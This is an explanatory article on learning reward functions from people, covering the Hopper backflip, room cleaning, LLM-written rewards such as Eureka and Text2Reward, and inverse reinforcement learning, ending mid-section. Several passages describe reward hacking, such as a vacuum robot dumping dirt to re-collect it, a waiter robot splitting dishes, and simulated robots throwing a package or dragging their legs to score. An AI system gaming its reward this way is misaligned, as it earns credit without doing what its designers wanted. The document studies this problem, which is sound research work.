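# Learning reward functions from people for tasks that call for judgement, such as backflips and room cleaning

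## The two tasks and the terms needed to discuss them

A learning machine's objective is a formula that scores its behaviour, and the machine learns to raise that score. An engineer usually writes the formula by hand, but for some tasks nobody can write a good one, even though almost anyone can see whether an attempt went well. Reward learning is the branch of machine learning that builds the formula from human behaviour or judgement instead.

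One such task is a backflip by Hopper, a one-legged robot in a physics simulator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained Hopper to flip backwards, land upright and repeat. They used people's choices between pairs of short clips, without any demonstrations of a backflip.

Cleaning a room is a more ordinary task but in some ways harder to define. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a survey of how learning machines might cause accidents, uses a fictional office-cleaning robot as its running example and covers how to stop such a robot from disturbing its surroundings while it works. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presents a set of small test worlds for learning agents, notes that a person who sets a goal usually expects the machine to respect unstated safety limits. For example, someone who asks for a clean floor also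 wants the vase left unbroken and the tax papers kept out of the bin. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts cleaning a room with choosing music for someone, where a machine has fewer ways to do damage.

### States, actions and rewards

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) defines the *state* of a system as the smallest set of facts that, together with what the controller does later, determines how the system will evolve. For Hopper, these facts are the position and tilt of the body, the angles of the joints and the speed of each part. For a cleaning robot, they include where every object in the room is, though its cameras cannot see most of the objects at any one moment. An *action* is what the robot does in one time step, such as the turning force it applies at each joint. A *policy*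 is the robot's rule for choosing an action in each state, and it may involve chance. Running a policy produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions in one attempted flip or cleaning session.

A *reward function* gives a number to each situation or action. The robot's objective is to make the total as large as possible over the whole trajectory, with later rewards counting for less:

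r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Suppose only a clean landing is rewarded, with a reward of 1, and it comes 50 steps after the robot begins to crouch. With γ at 0.99, the landing adds about 0.6 to the total counted from the crouch. With γ at 0.9 it adds about 0.005, and with γ at 0 it adds nothing, so the robot has no incentive to crouch. Practitioners therefore tend to pick a value close to 1. When outcomes depend on chance, the objective is the average of the discounted sum over the trajectories the policy might produce.

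*Reinforcement learning* means training a policy by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. The robot observes the state, acts, receives a reward and observes the next state, and an algorithm uses this experience to adjust the policy. The procedure takes the reward function as given. Games already have a score that can serve as the reward, but a reward function is much harder to write for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg, two examples from Christiano and colleagues. The reward has to be calculated from the robot's sensor readings, so someone would have to define "clean" as a calculation on camera images.

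### Judging, demonstrating and specifying

A person may be able to *judge* a task, which means telling a good performance from a bad one. They may be able to *demonstrate* it, or to *specify* it, which means writing down a reward function that a machine can safely maximise. Four tasks show that people can have some of these abilities without the others.

| Task | Judge | Demonstrate | Specify |
|---|---|---|---|
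| Chess | Yes, the rules settle who won | Yes, up to the level of the best players | Yes: win, draw or loss |
| Backflip by a one-legged robot | Yes, from short clips | Hardly, since no person has such a body | Not easily |
| Tidying a room | Mostly, though hidden damage takes time to find | Yes by hand, slowly through a robot | Not easily |
| Stunts with a remote-controlled helicopter | Yes, at least roughly | Only expert pilots | Not easily |

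Chess is the easy case because of its entry in the last column. A machine with a correct reward function does not need a teacher and can surpass every human player. Leike and colleagues cite the 37th move in one of AlphaGo's Go matches, which no human would have recommended and which turned the game in the program's favour. They observe that machines that follow demonstrations do not typically end up far above human level.

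The backflip and the helicopter stunt look alike, but they differ in how easily a person can demonstrate them. A helicopter pilot uses the same controls that a computer would, so a recorded flight can serve as a demonstration. Hopper, the robot that does the backflip, has no pilots. Christiano and colleagues say that robots with many joints and very non-human bodies are difficult for people to demonstrate with, and they found it unclear how to write a reward that would produce a backflip. The remaining option is for people to judge the robot's attempts.

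Leike and colleagues assume that for many tasks evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, though they present this as an intuition that has exceptions. If the whole output is a yes or a no, checking the answer may be as hard as finding it. Room cleaning challenges the assumption in a different way, because a person can see at a glance that the floor is clear but needs much longer to find out that the robot has thrown away a receipt or scratched the underside of a table. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* lists this as a separate problem, in which checking some parts of what people want takes too many resources to do often during training.

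### What people can provide, and what it costs them

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) proposed treating every kind of human input as a choice. The person picks one option from a set, which may be implicit, and the pick is evidence that the option has a high reward relative to the others. Their example is a grid with a rug and a goal, where the unknown reward function has separate weights for avoiding the rug, not getting it dirty and reaching the goal.

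A *demonstration* is a recording of a person doing the task, or moving the robot through it. The options are all the trajectories the person could have produced, so one demonstration rules out many reward functions. On the grid, a path that goes round the rug and ends at the goal rules out reward functions that favour walking on the rug, dirtying it or missing the goal.

Demonstrations also take a lot of labour, at least when a person has to produce them through a robot. For *PAIR* (2026), Pyo, Kim and colleagues recorded 340 demonstrations in a simulated smart home, with one operator steering a two-armed robot by hand-held controllers. The 5.7 hours of recordings took about 100 hours to make, including failed and repeated attempts, or roughly 18 minutes per demonstration. The ratio of working time to recorded time varies with the task and the equipment: *Zetta-RSR* (2026) reports 64 person-hours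 for 600 demonstrations with 24 hours of recorded movement. Filming people as they do the task themselves takes much less labour. In *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026), remote control required two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstration per person-hour, while filming required one person and yielded about 45 minutes. However, the filmed demonstrations show human arms, so they must be translated for the robot.

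A *comparison* is a person's statement that one of two recorded behaviours is better. The person has only two options, so the answer rules out fewer reward functions than a choice from a larger set would. If both paths on the grid reach the goal and one crosses the rug, the person's choice shows whether the rug's weight is positive or negative but doesn't reveal the goal's weight. But people can make comparisons very quickly. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one to two seconds, and the average question took three to five seconds to answer. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

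That speed depends on the material and on the person. Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026), in *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, asked ten adults with paralysis to compare videos of a kitchen robot behaving in different ways. A full set was 153 comparisons, but the participants completed about 41, at roughly 44 seconds each, before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. Waiting can also be a burden. Users in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) complained that the system took about 45 seconds to generate each question, and one of them found it tricky to work out what the comparison questions meant.

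*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that whether demonstrations or comparisons are more useful depends on how much of each a person can supply. In a small grid world, five demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions more than five comparisons did. With unlimited data, comparisons did better, because a person can compare any two trajectories, including two bad ones, whereas a demonstration only compares the best behaviour with the rest.

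A *rating* is a score for a single behaviour, such as the 1-to-10 scores used in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The rater needs only one clip to give a score, but has to mean the same thing by a 7 across hundreds of clips. Christiano and colleagues preferred comparisons mainly because they found that people were much more consistent when comparing than when scoring. A questionnaire is similar to a rating, but people use it to set the robot's behaviour directly, by ticking "slow" or "fast". Shankar and colleagues found that their questionnaire took about four minutes, far less than the comparisons, though they note that people understand words like "slow" differently.

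A *correction* improves on something the robot is already doing, as when a person pushes the arm away from a glass. Jeon and colleagues treat the options as all the pushes the person could have given. On their grid, a correction gives information about the rug but not the goal, since every corrected path still ends at the goal. Corrections can take little human time because the robot does most of the task itself. In *Zetta-RSR*, one operator supervised four robots through 600 runs in six to eight and a half hours, depending on the method and the model, and intervened by hand for only part of that time. Collecting 600 demonstrations took 64 person-hours, but this comparison somewhat overstates the time saved by corrections, since the robots had first trained on 300 demonstrations that took 32 person-hours.

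### Copying behaviour and inferring the reward behind it

Demonstrations can be used in two different ways. *Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, fits a policy directly to the recorded pairs of states and actions, so that the policy does what the person did in similar states. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from the demonstrated behaviour, and a policy is then trained to maximise that reward.

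Gammelli and colleagues explain the difference with a driver who crosses a city as fast as possible. A cloned policy may reproduce the right turn at a particular junction, but it has no example to copy at a junction the driver never visited. An inferred reward might instead favour roads with high speed limits and few stop signs, which also exist in other parts of the city. Copying also lets small errors accumulate. Each one takes the machine a little further from the situations in the recordings, which is likely to make its next choice worse.

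Likewise, an inferred reward might carry over to a new room when a copied motion does not. Suppose a person shows a robot how to put toys in a box and goes around a vase on the way. If someone then moves the vase, a robot that copies the motion still goes around the spot where the vase used to be. A function that rewards having the toys in the box and the vase upright still ranks the robot's options correctly. It can also do so for a robot with a different body, which may need a route that no human would take.

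Pyo and colleagues fitted two existing robot policies to their 340 demonstrations, then tested them on the same 40 chores with the objects in new places and the robot at a new starting point. Neither policy completed any of the 120 test episodes. This is weaker evidence against copying than it seems, because the robots lacked basic skills. Even when the researchers supplied a correct plan and let software operate the appliances, over 90% of the failed attempts stalled at moving to a place, picking something up or working a door. A reward function doesn't supply these skills. Someone still has to train a policy on it, or have the robot plan with it, in the new room.

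An inferred reward can also have errors that only show up in the new room. Larian and colleagues proved that even unlimited feedback from one environment can leave the reward function ambiguous if a second environment offers choices that the first did not. For example, a demonstration in a room without a vase contains no evidence about vases. In their experiments on simulated grids, feedback from well-chosen layouts produced rewards that worked almost perfectly in layouts the learner had never seen, while the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen layouts worked less well. The teacher in those experiments was a program that knew the true reward, which no householder could write down.

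### Two meanings of "subjective"

Both the backflip and the clean room can be called subjective, a word that covers two separate difficulties. In the first sense, a standard is subjective when people share it but cannot put it into words. Most viewers would agree that a flip ending in a fall is worse than one ending upright, but few could write a formula for a good flip. Leike and colleagues are hopeful about such standards because machines learned to tell cats from dogs using labelled pictures, without anyone defining a cat. They expect that enough human feedback could convey a user's intentions in a similar way.

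In the other sense, a standard is subjective when people differ on it. One person may see a pile of papers on a desk as mess, while another sees work in progress. More feedback from both will give a more exact measure of their disagreement, but it won't settle what the robot should do with the papers. It can also be hard to tell which difficulty is present. Two people who disagree about whether a robot is "slow" may want different speeds, or may want the same speed but use the word differently. Leike and colleagues separate the technical problem from the question of whose preferences a machine should follow and how to trade them off, and they consider only a single machine with a single user.

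## Why a written reward often misses what people want

Writing a reward for a backflip is hard but possible. When OpenAI announced the backflip that Hopper had learned from comparisons, it also published a reward function that its staff had written by hand for the same robot in about two hours. *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the full formula, so readers can work out what it rewards and what it leaves out.

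### The hand-written backflip

At each time step, the robot receives this reward:

backward rotation × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward speed)

Every quantity comes from readings that the simulator supplies. The Farama Foundation, which maintains the simulated Hopper, documents what each reading measures.

*Backward rotation* is how fast the body is turning backwards. It multiplies everything else, so Hopper earns nothing if it doesn't turn, however high it hops, and normally earns a negative reward if it turns forwards. If the terms were added instead, Hopper could earn reward for jumping without flipping. Turning speed added up over time gives the total angle turned, so the formula roughly counts backward turns.

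*Height* is the height of the top of the robot, about 1.25 metres when it stands. If Hopper turns backwards at 5 radians per second at that height, and the last two terms are zero, it earns 5 × 1.375, or about 6.9. Half a metre higher, it earns about 7.6. The term mildly encourages a jump, which gives the robot room to turn. The extra half metre adds only 11% to the reward, while turning twice as fast doubles it.

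*Joint effort* is the total power the motors deliver, calculated by multiplying the turning force at each of the three joints by that joint's speed and adding the results. It is positive when a motor pushes a joint the way it is already moving, as in a strong take-off, and negative when the motor brakes. The term therefore encourages a powerful jump but slightly discourages the braking needed for a soft landing. Very hard braking could even make the sum in brackets negative, and the formula would then reward turning forwards.

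*Backward speed* has the smallest weight. Moving backwards at one metre per second adds only 0.05 to the sum in brackets.

The formula has no term for the landing. It doesn't use body tilt or joint angles, so an upside-down robot gets the same reward as an upright one if their height and movements match. A crash lowers the reward only indirectly, because it is hard for the robot to keep turning while lying on the ground. The formula also has no term for pausing between flips, or for anything else a viewer might call good form.

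OpenAI's staff report that the formula still made the robot flip, but that the result was "a lot less elegant" than the flip learned from comparisons, which also took less human time. They were judging their own method by eye. The human time is also not equivalent, because writing the formula took a specialist, while almost anyone can compare clips. The example is weak evidence that a written reward fails outright. It better supports the claim that a written reward captures what is easy to measure (here, turning) and misses the rest.

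### Two faults in a cleaning reward

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) retells an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. A designer makes the seemingly reasonable choice to reward a vacuum robot each time it cleans up dirt, but the robot earns the most reward by repeatedly dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again.

Suppose a robot receives a reward of 1 for each patch of dirt it collects, collecting and dumping take one step each, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. A robot that collects ten patches in ten steps and then stops receives a discounted total of about 9.6. A robot that dumps and collects the same patch forever receives about 50. The designer could fix this particular fault by rewarding the robot for each step the floor is clean, so that dumping dirt would reduce its reward.

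Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, describe a robot waiter that earns 1 for each dish it serves, with discounting to make it work quickly. They list what might go wrong and call the list incomplete:

- The robot tracks dirt and oil over the furniture, because it has a reason to hurry and no reason to clean.
- It knocks over a cabinet of wine bottles, or slides plates across the table and topples the glasses.
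- It keeps trying to serve during an emergency such as a power cut, when people would want it to get out of the way.
- It serves empty plates or dishes that nobody wants, or splits one dish into several to raise the count.

The empty plates and the recycled dirt come from rewarding the wrong thing. The designer wanted to feed diners and keep the floor clean, but rewarded the number of dishes served and the act of cleaning. The robot can earn these rewards without achieving either goal. This is reward hacking, which Shah and Krasheninnikov call specification gaming.

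The broken bottles have a different cause. The robot may be delivering a complete dish to someone who ordered it, which is what the designer meant to reward. The fault is that the reward *leaves out things that should stay as they are*. With γ at 0.99, arriving two steps sooner raises the value of a dish by about 2%. Because the formula includes no penalty for broken bottles, even this small gain makes the short cut past the cabinet the better plan. A more skilful robot would find such short cuts more reliably.

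Shah and Krasheninnikov have a plausible explanation for why designers make this second mistake so easily. People want a great many things to stay the same, and they are so used to those things staying the same that they forget to mention them.

### Why adding penalties does not end

A designer can add a penalty for each unwanted effect, but must anticipate the effect, have a sensor that can detect it, and choose a weight that reflects how bad it is.

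For the wine cabinet, the robot must be able to tell a broken bottle from an intact one, even when the bottle has rolled out of view. The designer must then choose the size of the penalty. If the penalty for a broken bottle equals the reward for serving five dishes, the robot will break one whenever that lets it serve six more. If it equals the reward for a million dishes, a one in 100,000 chance of bumping the cabinet and breaking a bottle cancels the reward for ten dishes, and the robot may get the most reward by staying in the kitchen. The penalty may also make the robot avoid the cabinet by squeezing past the diners, which the designer must anticipate too.

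Experts also struggle to write good rewards. *EUREKA* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by trial and error, and 89% said their rewards were not the best possible.

Instead of listing the changes a robot should avoid, a designer could penalise every change it makes, compared with what would have happened if it had done nothing. Shah and Krasheninnikov object that this also penalises changes people want. A robot asked for coffee might buy a cup rather than make one, because making it affects the water supply and the coffee machine. The robot needs to know which changes are bad, and the way people have left the room is one source of evidence.

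### Letting a language model write the reward

Perhaps a language model could write the reward instead of a human designer. Its training text includes plenty about broken glasses and muddy floors, and it can write code. If it can also tune the reward's weights by trial and error, there may be no need to infer rewards from human behaviour. This is a serious objection to reward learning, and two systems from 2023 supported it.

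In *TEXT2REWARD*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's language model GPT-4 a short instruction and a description, in Python code, of the robot and its surroundings. GPT-4 wrote a reward function as a short program. The researchers ran the program to catch errors, sent any error messages back to GPT-4 to fix, and trained a policy on the resulting reward. They tested 17 manipulation tasks, such as opening a drawer, for which experts had already written rewards. GPT-4's rewards did about as well as the experts' or better on 13 of them, even though the researchers had chosen the training settings to suit the experts' rewards.

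They also tried six movements that had no expert reward, including a front flip and a back flip by Hopper. The front flip succeeded in 99 of 100 attempts and the back flip in all 100. The researchers judged success themselves, by watching the videos and agreeing on a verdict.

Nothing in the published back-flip program favours a backward flip over a forward one. Its rotation term is the absolute speed of the foot joint (the robot's ankle), which is the same whichever way the joint turns. The simulator has a separate reading for the rotation of the whole body, which OpenAI's formula uses but this program doesn't. Another term rewards forward travel and penalises backward travel ten times as heavily. The remaining terms subtract 100 when the body is too low or certain joint angles are negative, and 50 when the robot moves too slowly. The front-flip program does specify a direction, and it penalises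 the robot for being far from one full turn.

Hopper may have flipped backwards every time because a backward roll happened to be the easiest way to earn this reward, or the printed sample may differ from the program that produced the reported result. In either case, a reader of the code could not have predicted a back flip. The evidence that the robot did one comes from people who watched it.

Xie and colleagues also had people correct the results. After training, a user watches a video and describes the problem in plain words, and GPT-4 rewrites the reward. For example, the instruction for a four-legged robot to lie down didn't specify which way up it should be, so the user had to add that. In another test, a robot arm stacked one cube on another but did not let go, and the user told it to release the cube. The original reward already gave 5 per step for letting go and at most 3 for holding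 on, so the objective was right, but training had not found the better option. A useful reward has to guide the learner towards the goal as well as define it. With two rounds of corrections, the success rate rose from zero to almost 100% when GPT-4 had started from an example reward for another task, and rose less when it had not. The researchers acted as the user in these tests.

They also discuss housework, though only as an illustration. "Clean up the desk" is harder to learn from than "pick up the items and put them in the drawer below." They treat the two instructions as having the same intent and attribute the difference in difficulty to the intermediate steps in the longer one. But the longer one also specifies what counts as a clean desk. Someone who wants the papers left out and the cups taken to the kitchen would need to give a different instruction.

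### Eureka and the score it needs

Ma and colleagues' system, Eureka, automated the trial and error. GPT-4 read the simulator's source code and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained a policy on each one, kept the best reward, and gave GPT-4 a summary of how each part of that reward had changed during training. GPT-4 then wrote 16 more. Each run had five such rounds, and the researchers did five runs for each task.

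Ma and colleagues report that, across 29 tasks and 10 kinds of robot, Eureka outperformed expert-written rewards on 83% of tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. The 83% seems to include ties, since the detailed results show that Eureka matched or beat the experts on 24 of the 29 tasks. Eureka also improved on rewards that people had written, even poor ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that people generally know which quantities matter but are less good at turning them into a reward. If that is right, a language model is most useful for choosing how to weight those quantities.

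However, Eureka needs a score to pick the best of its 16 candidates. The benchmarks supplied one for every task, and for the 20 tasks with a pair of robotic hands it was a simple test of success or failure. People had therefore already specified what counted as success, and Eureka found a reward that made success easier to learn. Nobody knows how to write such a score for a backflip or a tidy room.

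Ma and colleagues note that a score may not fully match what people want, and that open-ended tasks may not have one. To test an alternative, they had a person describe what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, and GPT-4 revised the reward after each description. They then showed 20 people videos of this runner and of one trained on Eureka's best automatic reward. A large majority preferred the runner trained with human feedback, even though it was a little slower.

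### Replacing the human viewer

Later systems replaced the viewer with a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) describes work from 2025 that used such models to filter out unsafe rewards, or to add a reward for behaviour that matched a description. The paper's own system uses GPT-5 to divide an instruction into subtasks, watch videos of the trained robot, score each subtask and rewrite the reward to fix what went wrong.

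They compared it with Eureka, also running on GPT-5, and with the rewards that came with the benchmarks. The tests covered 12 tabletop tasks for a robot arm and four tasks for a humanoid. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

| Source of the reward | Tabletop: followed the instruction | Tabletop: reached the goal | Humanoid: followed the instruction | Humanoid: reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
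| Reward Design Agent | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Human experts | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 or 0.25 | 0.05 or 0.08 |

Lee and colleagues give two figures for the experts' rewards on the humanoid tasks, both very low. By 2026, language models were clearly better than the benchmarks' own designers at writing rewards for these tasks. But the rewards they wrote could still miss part of what people wanted. On the humanoid tasks, Eureka reached the goal more often than the newer system but followed the instruction less well. When the instruction was to walk up to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to a target, Eureka's robot threw the package to the target.

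The newer system began with a similar fault. Its robot soon moved the package to the target every time, but it did so by leaning on the package with its torso, and it scored only 0.30 for following the instruction. GPT-5 detected this in the videos and changed the reward so that pushing the package forward counted only when both hands were touching it. The score eventually rose to 0.68. The instruction called for contact but didn't mention hands. The language model added that detail, a sensible guess at something the person had left out.

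GPT-4.1, another OpenAI model, scored how well each policy followed the instruction. It rated five videos of each policy four times, and nobody asked people whether they agreed with the ratings.

Other work in 2026 focused on how to search for a good reward. In *RF-Agent*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model explore a tree of rewards, which makes better use of earlier attempts than always refining the current best. They reported strong results on 17 control tasks. In *ROOT*, Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026) combined a similar tree with a model that watches videos. Their example of a bad result is a four-legged robot that is told to trot but instead pulls itself along with its front legs and drags its hind legs. It still earns a high reward because it moves forward.

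Sadikoglu and colleagues had both a video model and people judge ROOT's behaviour. Across seven tasks, the video model gave ROOT an average of 4.14 out of 5 for matching the request, against 3.56 for the best of five earlier methods. Human viewers showed a slight to modest preference for ROOT, choosing its behaviour in 51% to 63% of pairs. The video model's ratings also conflicted with measurements of how the robot moved. For a sideways crab-crawl, it rated ROOT 4.44 and Text2Reward 2.72, but Text2Reward's robot scored higher on the timing of its footfalls, at about 65% against 48%. Text2Reward's timing score varied a lot between tests, however.

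### The judgement that remains

Language models now do much of the work of turning a known goal into reward code and balancing the reward's terms. They also reduce the need for a person to foresee every requirement. But these systems still need a way to judge whether the robot did what people wanted. Text2Reward relied on a person watching videos, and Eureka relied on a score that people had written in advance. The 2026 systems use a model, so the result depends on how well the model's judgement matches people's.

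A general-purpose model may not judge a robot's attempts well enough without further training. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a survey, describes systems in which a model judges the outcomes and decides what the robot should practise next, so that training continues without a person. In one system it covers, simply prompting a vision-language model to recognise success brought little improvement and could make performance on harder tasks worse. The feedback became useful when it came from a *reward model*, a network trained to predict the reward for a piece of behaviour. This reward model had learned from labelled recordings of attempts by experts and by the robot.

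Cleaning is also harder to judge than most of these tasks. A simulator gives the reward program the exact position of every cube and joint, but that information isn't available in a real room. A model that watches video can detect a robot throwing a package, but finding hidden damage is at least as hard for it as for a person.

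## How a reward function is inferred from demonstrations

The way someone cleans a room shows something about what they want from a clean room, even if they could not write it down. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain the person's behaviour.

Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments*, introduced the problem of inferring a reward function from behaviour. According to a literature review, *Towards Sample-Efficiency and Generalization of Transfer and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the inputs are someone's behaviour over time and a model of their environment, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, then put the problem in a mathematical form that a computer could solve. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and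 Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, quote the two uses Ng and Russell had in mind: modelling how people and animals learn, and giving a machine a reward function that lets it do a task well.

The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), an introduction to the subject, opens with backflips and room cleaning as examples of tasks that are hard for machines. Methods that infer a reward function from demonstrations suit room cleaning better than the backflip, which Hopper learned from comparisons.

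### What an optimal demonstration implies

Ng and Russell assumed that the person acts optimally. In every state, the demonstrated action must then be at least as good as every alternative. For a reward that depends only on the state, the condition for each alternative action a is:

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of every state. P₁ is a table of probabilities for moving from each state to each other state under the demonstrated action, Pₐ is the same table for the alternative, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the discounted total reward from each state if the person keeps acting as demonstrated. The condition therefore requires the demonstrated action to lead, on average, to states worth at least as much as those the alternative leads to.

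Suppose a room is either dirty or clean. A person cleans it when it is dirty and keeps it clean afterwards, although they could leave it dirty or mess it up. This behaviour is optimal if a clean room has at least as high a reward as a dirty one. Rewards of 1 for clean and 0 for dirty meet this condition, but so do 100 and 99, or 0 and 0. The last pair works because all behaviour is optimal when every state has a reward of zero.

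Ng and Russell therefore needed a way to choose among the many rewards that fit. They preferred rewards under which the demonstrated action beats the next best by a wide margin, and they penalised large rewards, which tends to leave only a few states with any reward. Linear programming, a standard technique, can find the best reward by these criteria. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) builds in a similar preference when it defines the problem as finding a reward under which the expert is *uniquely* optimal. These preferences are sensible ways to avoid an uninformative reward, but the researcher chooses them, so they are not evidence about what the person wants.

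### Matching feature totals

A real room has far too many states for a table of rewards. Researchers usually build the reward from a short list of features instead:

R = w · φ = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

Here φ (phi) is the list of feature values, such as the number of dirt patches removed and the number of vases broken, and w is the list of weights. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) still states the problem this way.

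*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) used driving as its main example. A driver trades off speed, distance from other cars, choice of lane and many other factors. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could confidently write down how much weight each factor should get.

Room cleaning has the same kind of trade-off. Suppose a person cleans a room many times and always takes one of three routes:

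| Route | Patches of dirt removed | Vases broken | How often the person takes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 10% |
| B | 2 | 0 | 80% |
| C (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 10% |

On average, the person removes 1.9 patches and breaks 0.1 vases per attempt. These averages are the person's *feature totals*. (Abbeel and Ng discount later features by γ, which this example ignores.)

Abbeel and Ng look for a policy with the same feature totals as the person. They can do this without finding the right weights, w, because a policy's average reward is w multiplied by its feature totals, so two policies with the same totals earn the same average reward whatever the weights. For example, if the robot and the person both average 1.9 patches and 0.1 broken vases, they earn the same average reward whether a vase is worth three patches or three hundred.

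The robot's totals only need to be close to the person's. If μ is the robot's list of totals, μ′ is the person's, and w is the list of true weights, their true rewards differ by w · (μ − μ′). The size of this difference is at most the length of w times the distance between the two lists. Abbeel and Ng scale w so that its length is at most 1, so if the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the person's, its true reward is also within ε of the person's.

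Their method for finding such a policy has four steps:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the person outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if the margin is very small.
4. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to train a policy on those weights, add its totals to the list, and go back to step 2.

If no single policy on the list matches the person, the robot can still match them on average by picking one of the policies at random before each attempt. In the cleaning example, the only mixture of routes with the right totals is 10% A, 80% B and 10% C, so the robot would break vases exactly as often as the person does. The method guarantees that the robot will do about as well as the person, but the robot also reproduces the person's mistakes.

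### Good driving from doubtful weights

Abbeel and Ng tested the method in a driving simulator. One of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles, some deliberately dangerous, and the method then looked for a policy to match each style. Five of the method's 15 features described the car's position across the road, and the other ten described the distance to the nearest car in its lane. After 30 rounds, the researchers chose a policy by inspection.

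| Style | Time in collision, demonstrated | Time in collision, learned | Weight on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nice: avoid collisions, prefer the right lane | 0% | 0.01% | −0.077 |
| Nasty: hit as many cars as possible | 11.7% | 13.3% | +0.234 |
| Right lane, leaving the road to avoid cars | 0% | 0% | −0.106 |
| Off the road, returning to hit cars | 6.0% | 5.7% | +0.108 |
| Middle lane, ignoring other cars | 6.0% | 5.4% | +0.009 |

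The learned policies drove much like the demonstrator in all five styles. Most of the weights also make sense, penalizing collisions when the driver avoided them and rewarding them when the driver sought them out. But for the middle-lane style, the right lane received a penalty of 0.51 and the left lane only 0.28, though the style gave no reason to treat them differently. The car still stayed in the middle lane all the time, as the driver had. Abbeel and Ng state that their theory gives no guarantee about the weights.

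That is fine if the robot only has to repeat the task under the same conditions. It matters more if someone reuses the weights on a road where the middle lane is closed and the car has to choose between the other two.

The method also needed few demonstrations in practice. For 15 features, the proof guarantees that about 19,000 demonstrations are enough to come within a tenth of the largest possible total with 95% confidence, but one two-minute drive was enough to reproduce each style. In a separate test on a large grid, where a few regions carried a reward, the method came close to the expert's performance after a handful of demonstrations. Methods that copied the expert's actions needed far more or never came that close.

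### Allowing for imperfect choices

The person in the cleaning example takes all three routes, which is optimal in Ng and Russell's sense only if all three earn the same reward. Doing nothing earns zero, so removing two patches must also earn zero, which means dirt has zero weight. Route A then earns zero only if broken vases also have zero weight. The only reward that fits is therefore zero for everything, which does not explain why the person takes route B 80% of the time.

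Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a model that allows for imperfect behaviour. They kept the requirement that predicted feature totals match the demonstrated ones. In most problems, many probability distributions over trajectories meet this requirement. To avoid assuming any preference that the feature totals do not require, they chose the distribution with the highest *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread.

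The formula follows from a standard calculation. The quantity to maximise is the entropy, −ΣP ln P, where P is the probability of a trajectory and the sum runs over all trajectories. The probabilities must add up to 1, and the average features must equal the demonstrated totals. The usual way to handle such constraints is to multiply each by an unknown number and add it to the quantity being maximised. Let w be the numbers for the features. Setting the derivative with respect to each P to zero gives:

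−ln P(trajectory) − 1 + w · φ(trajectory) + constant = 0

Here φ(trajectory) is the list of features added up along that trajectory. Rearranging gives:

P(trajectory) = exp(w · φ(trajectory)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(w · φ) over all possible trajectories, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The numbers w, which enforce the constraints, also act as reward weights.

A person who chooses like this is *Boltzmann-rational*. They choose better options more often than worse ones, with probability proportional to the exponential of each option's value. Two trajectories with the same reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. As the weights increase from near zero to large values, the person goes from choosing almost at random to nearly always choosing the best option.

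AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) lists three standard models of behaviour in the field: optimality, Boltzmann rationality, and a version of maximum entropy for uncertain outcomes. People make systematic mistakes that none of these models describe.

Researchers can apply the Boltzmann formula to whole trajectories, as Ziebart and colleagues do, or to one action at a time, and the two versions can give different predictions. Suppose three equally good paths lead across a room, and two of them share their first few steps. The whole-trajectory version gives each path a probability of one third. The action-by-action version gives the separate path one half and the other two a quarter each, because the person is equally likely to go either way at the start. Ziebart and colleagues considered the unequal split a fault, since paths with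 equal rewards should be equally likely.

### Working out the price of a vase

The formula gives definite weights for the three cleaning routes. Route C earns nothing, so it works as a baseline.

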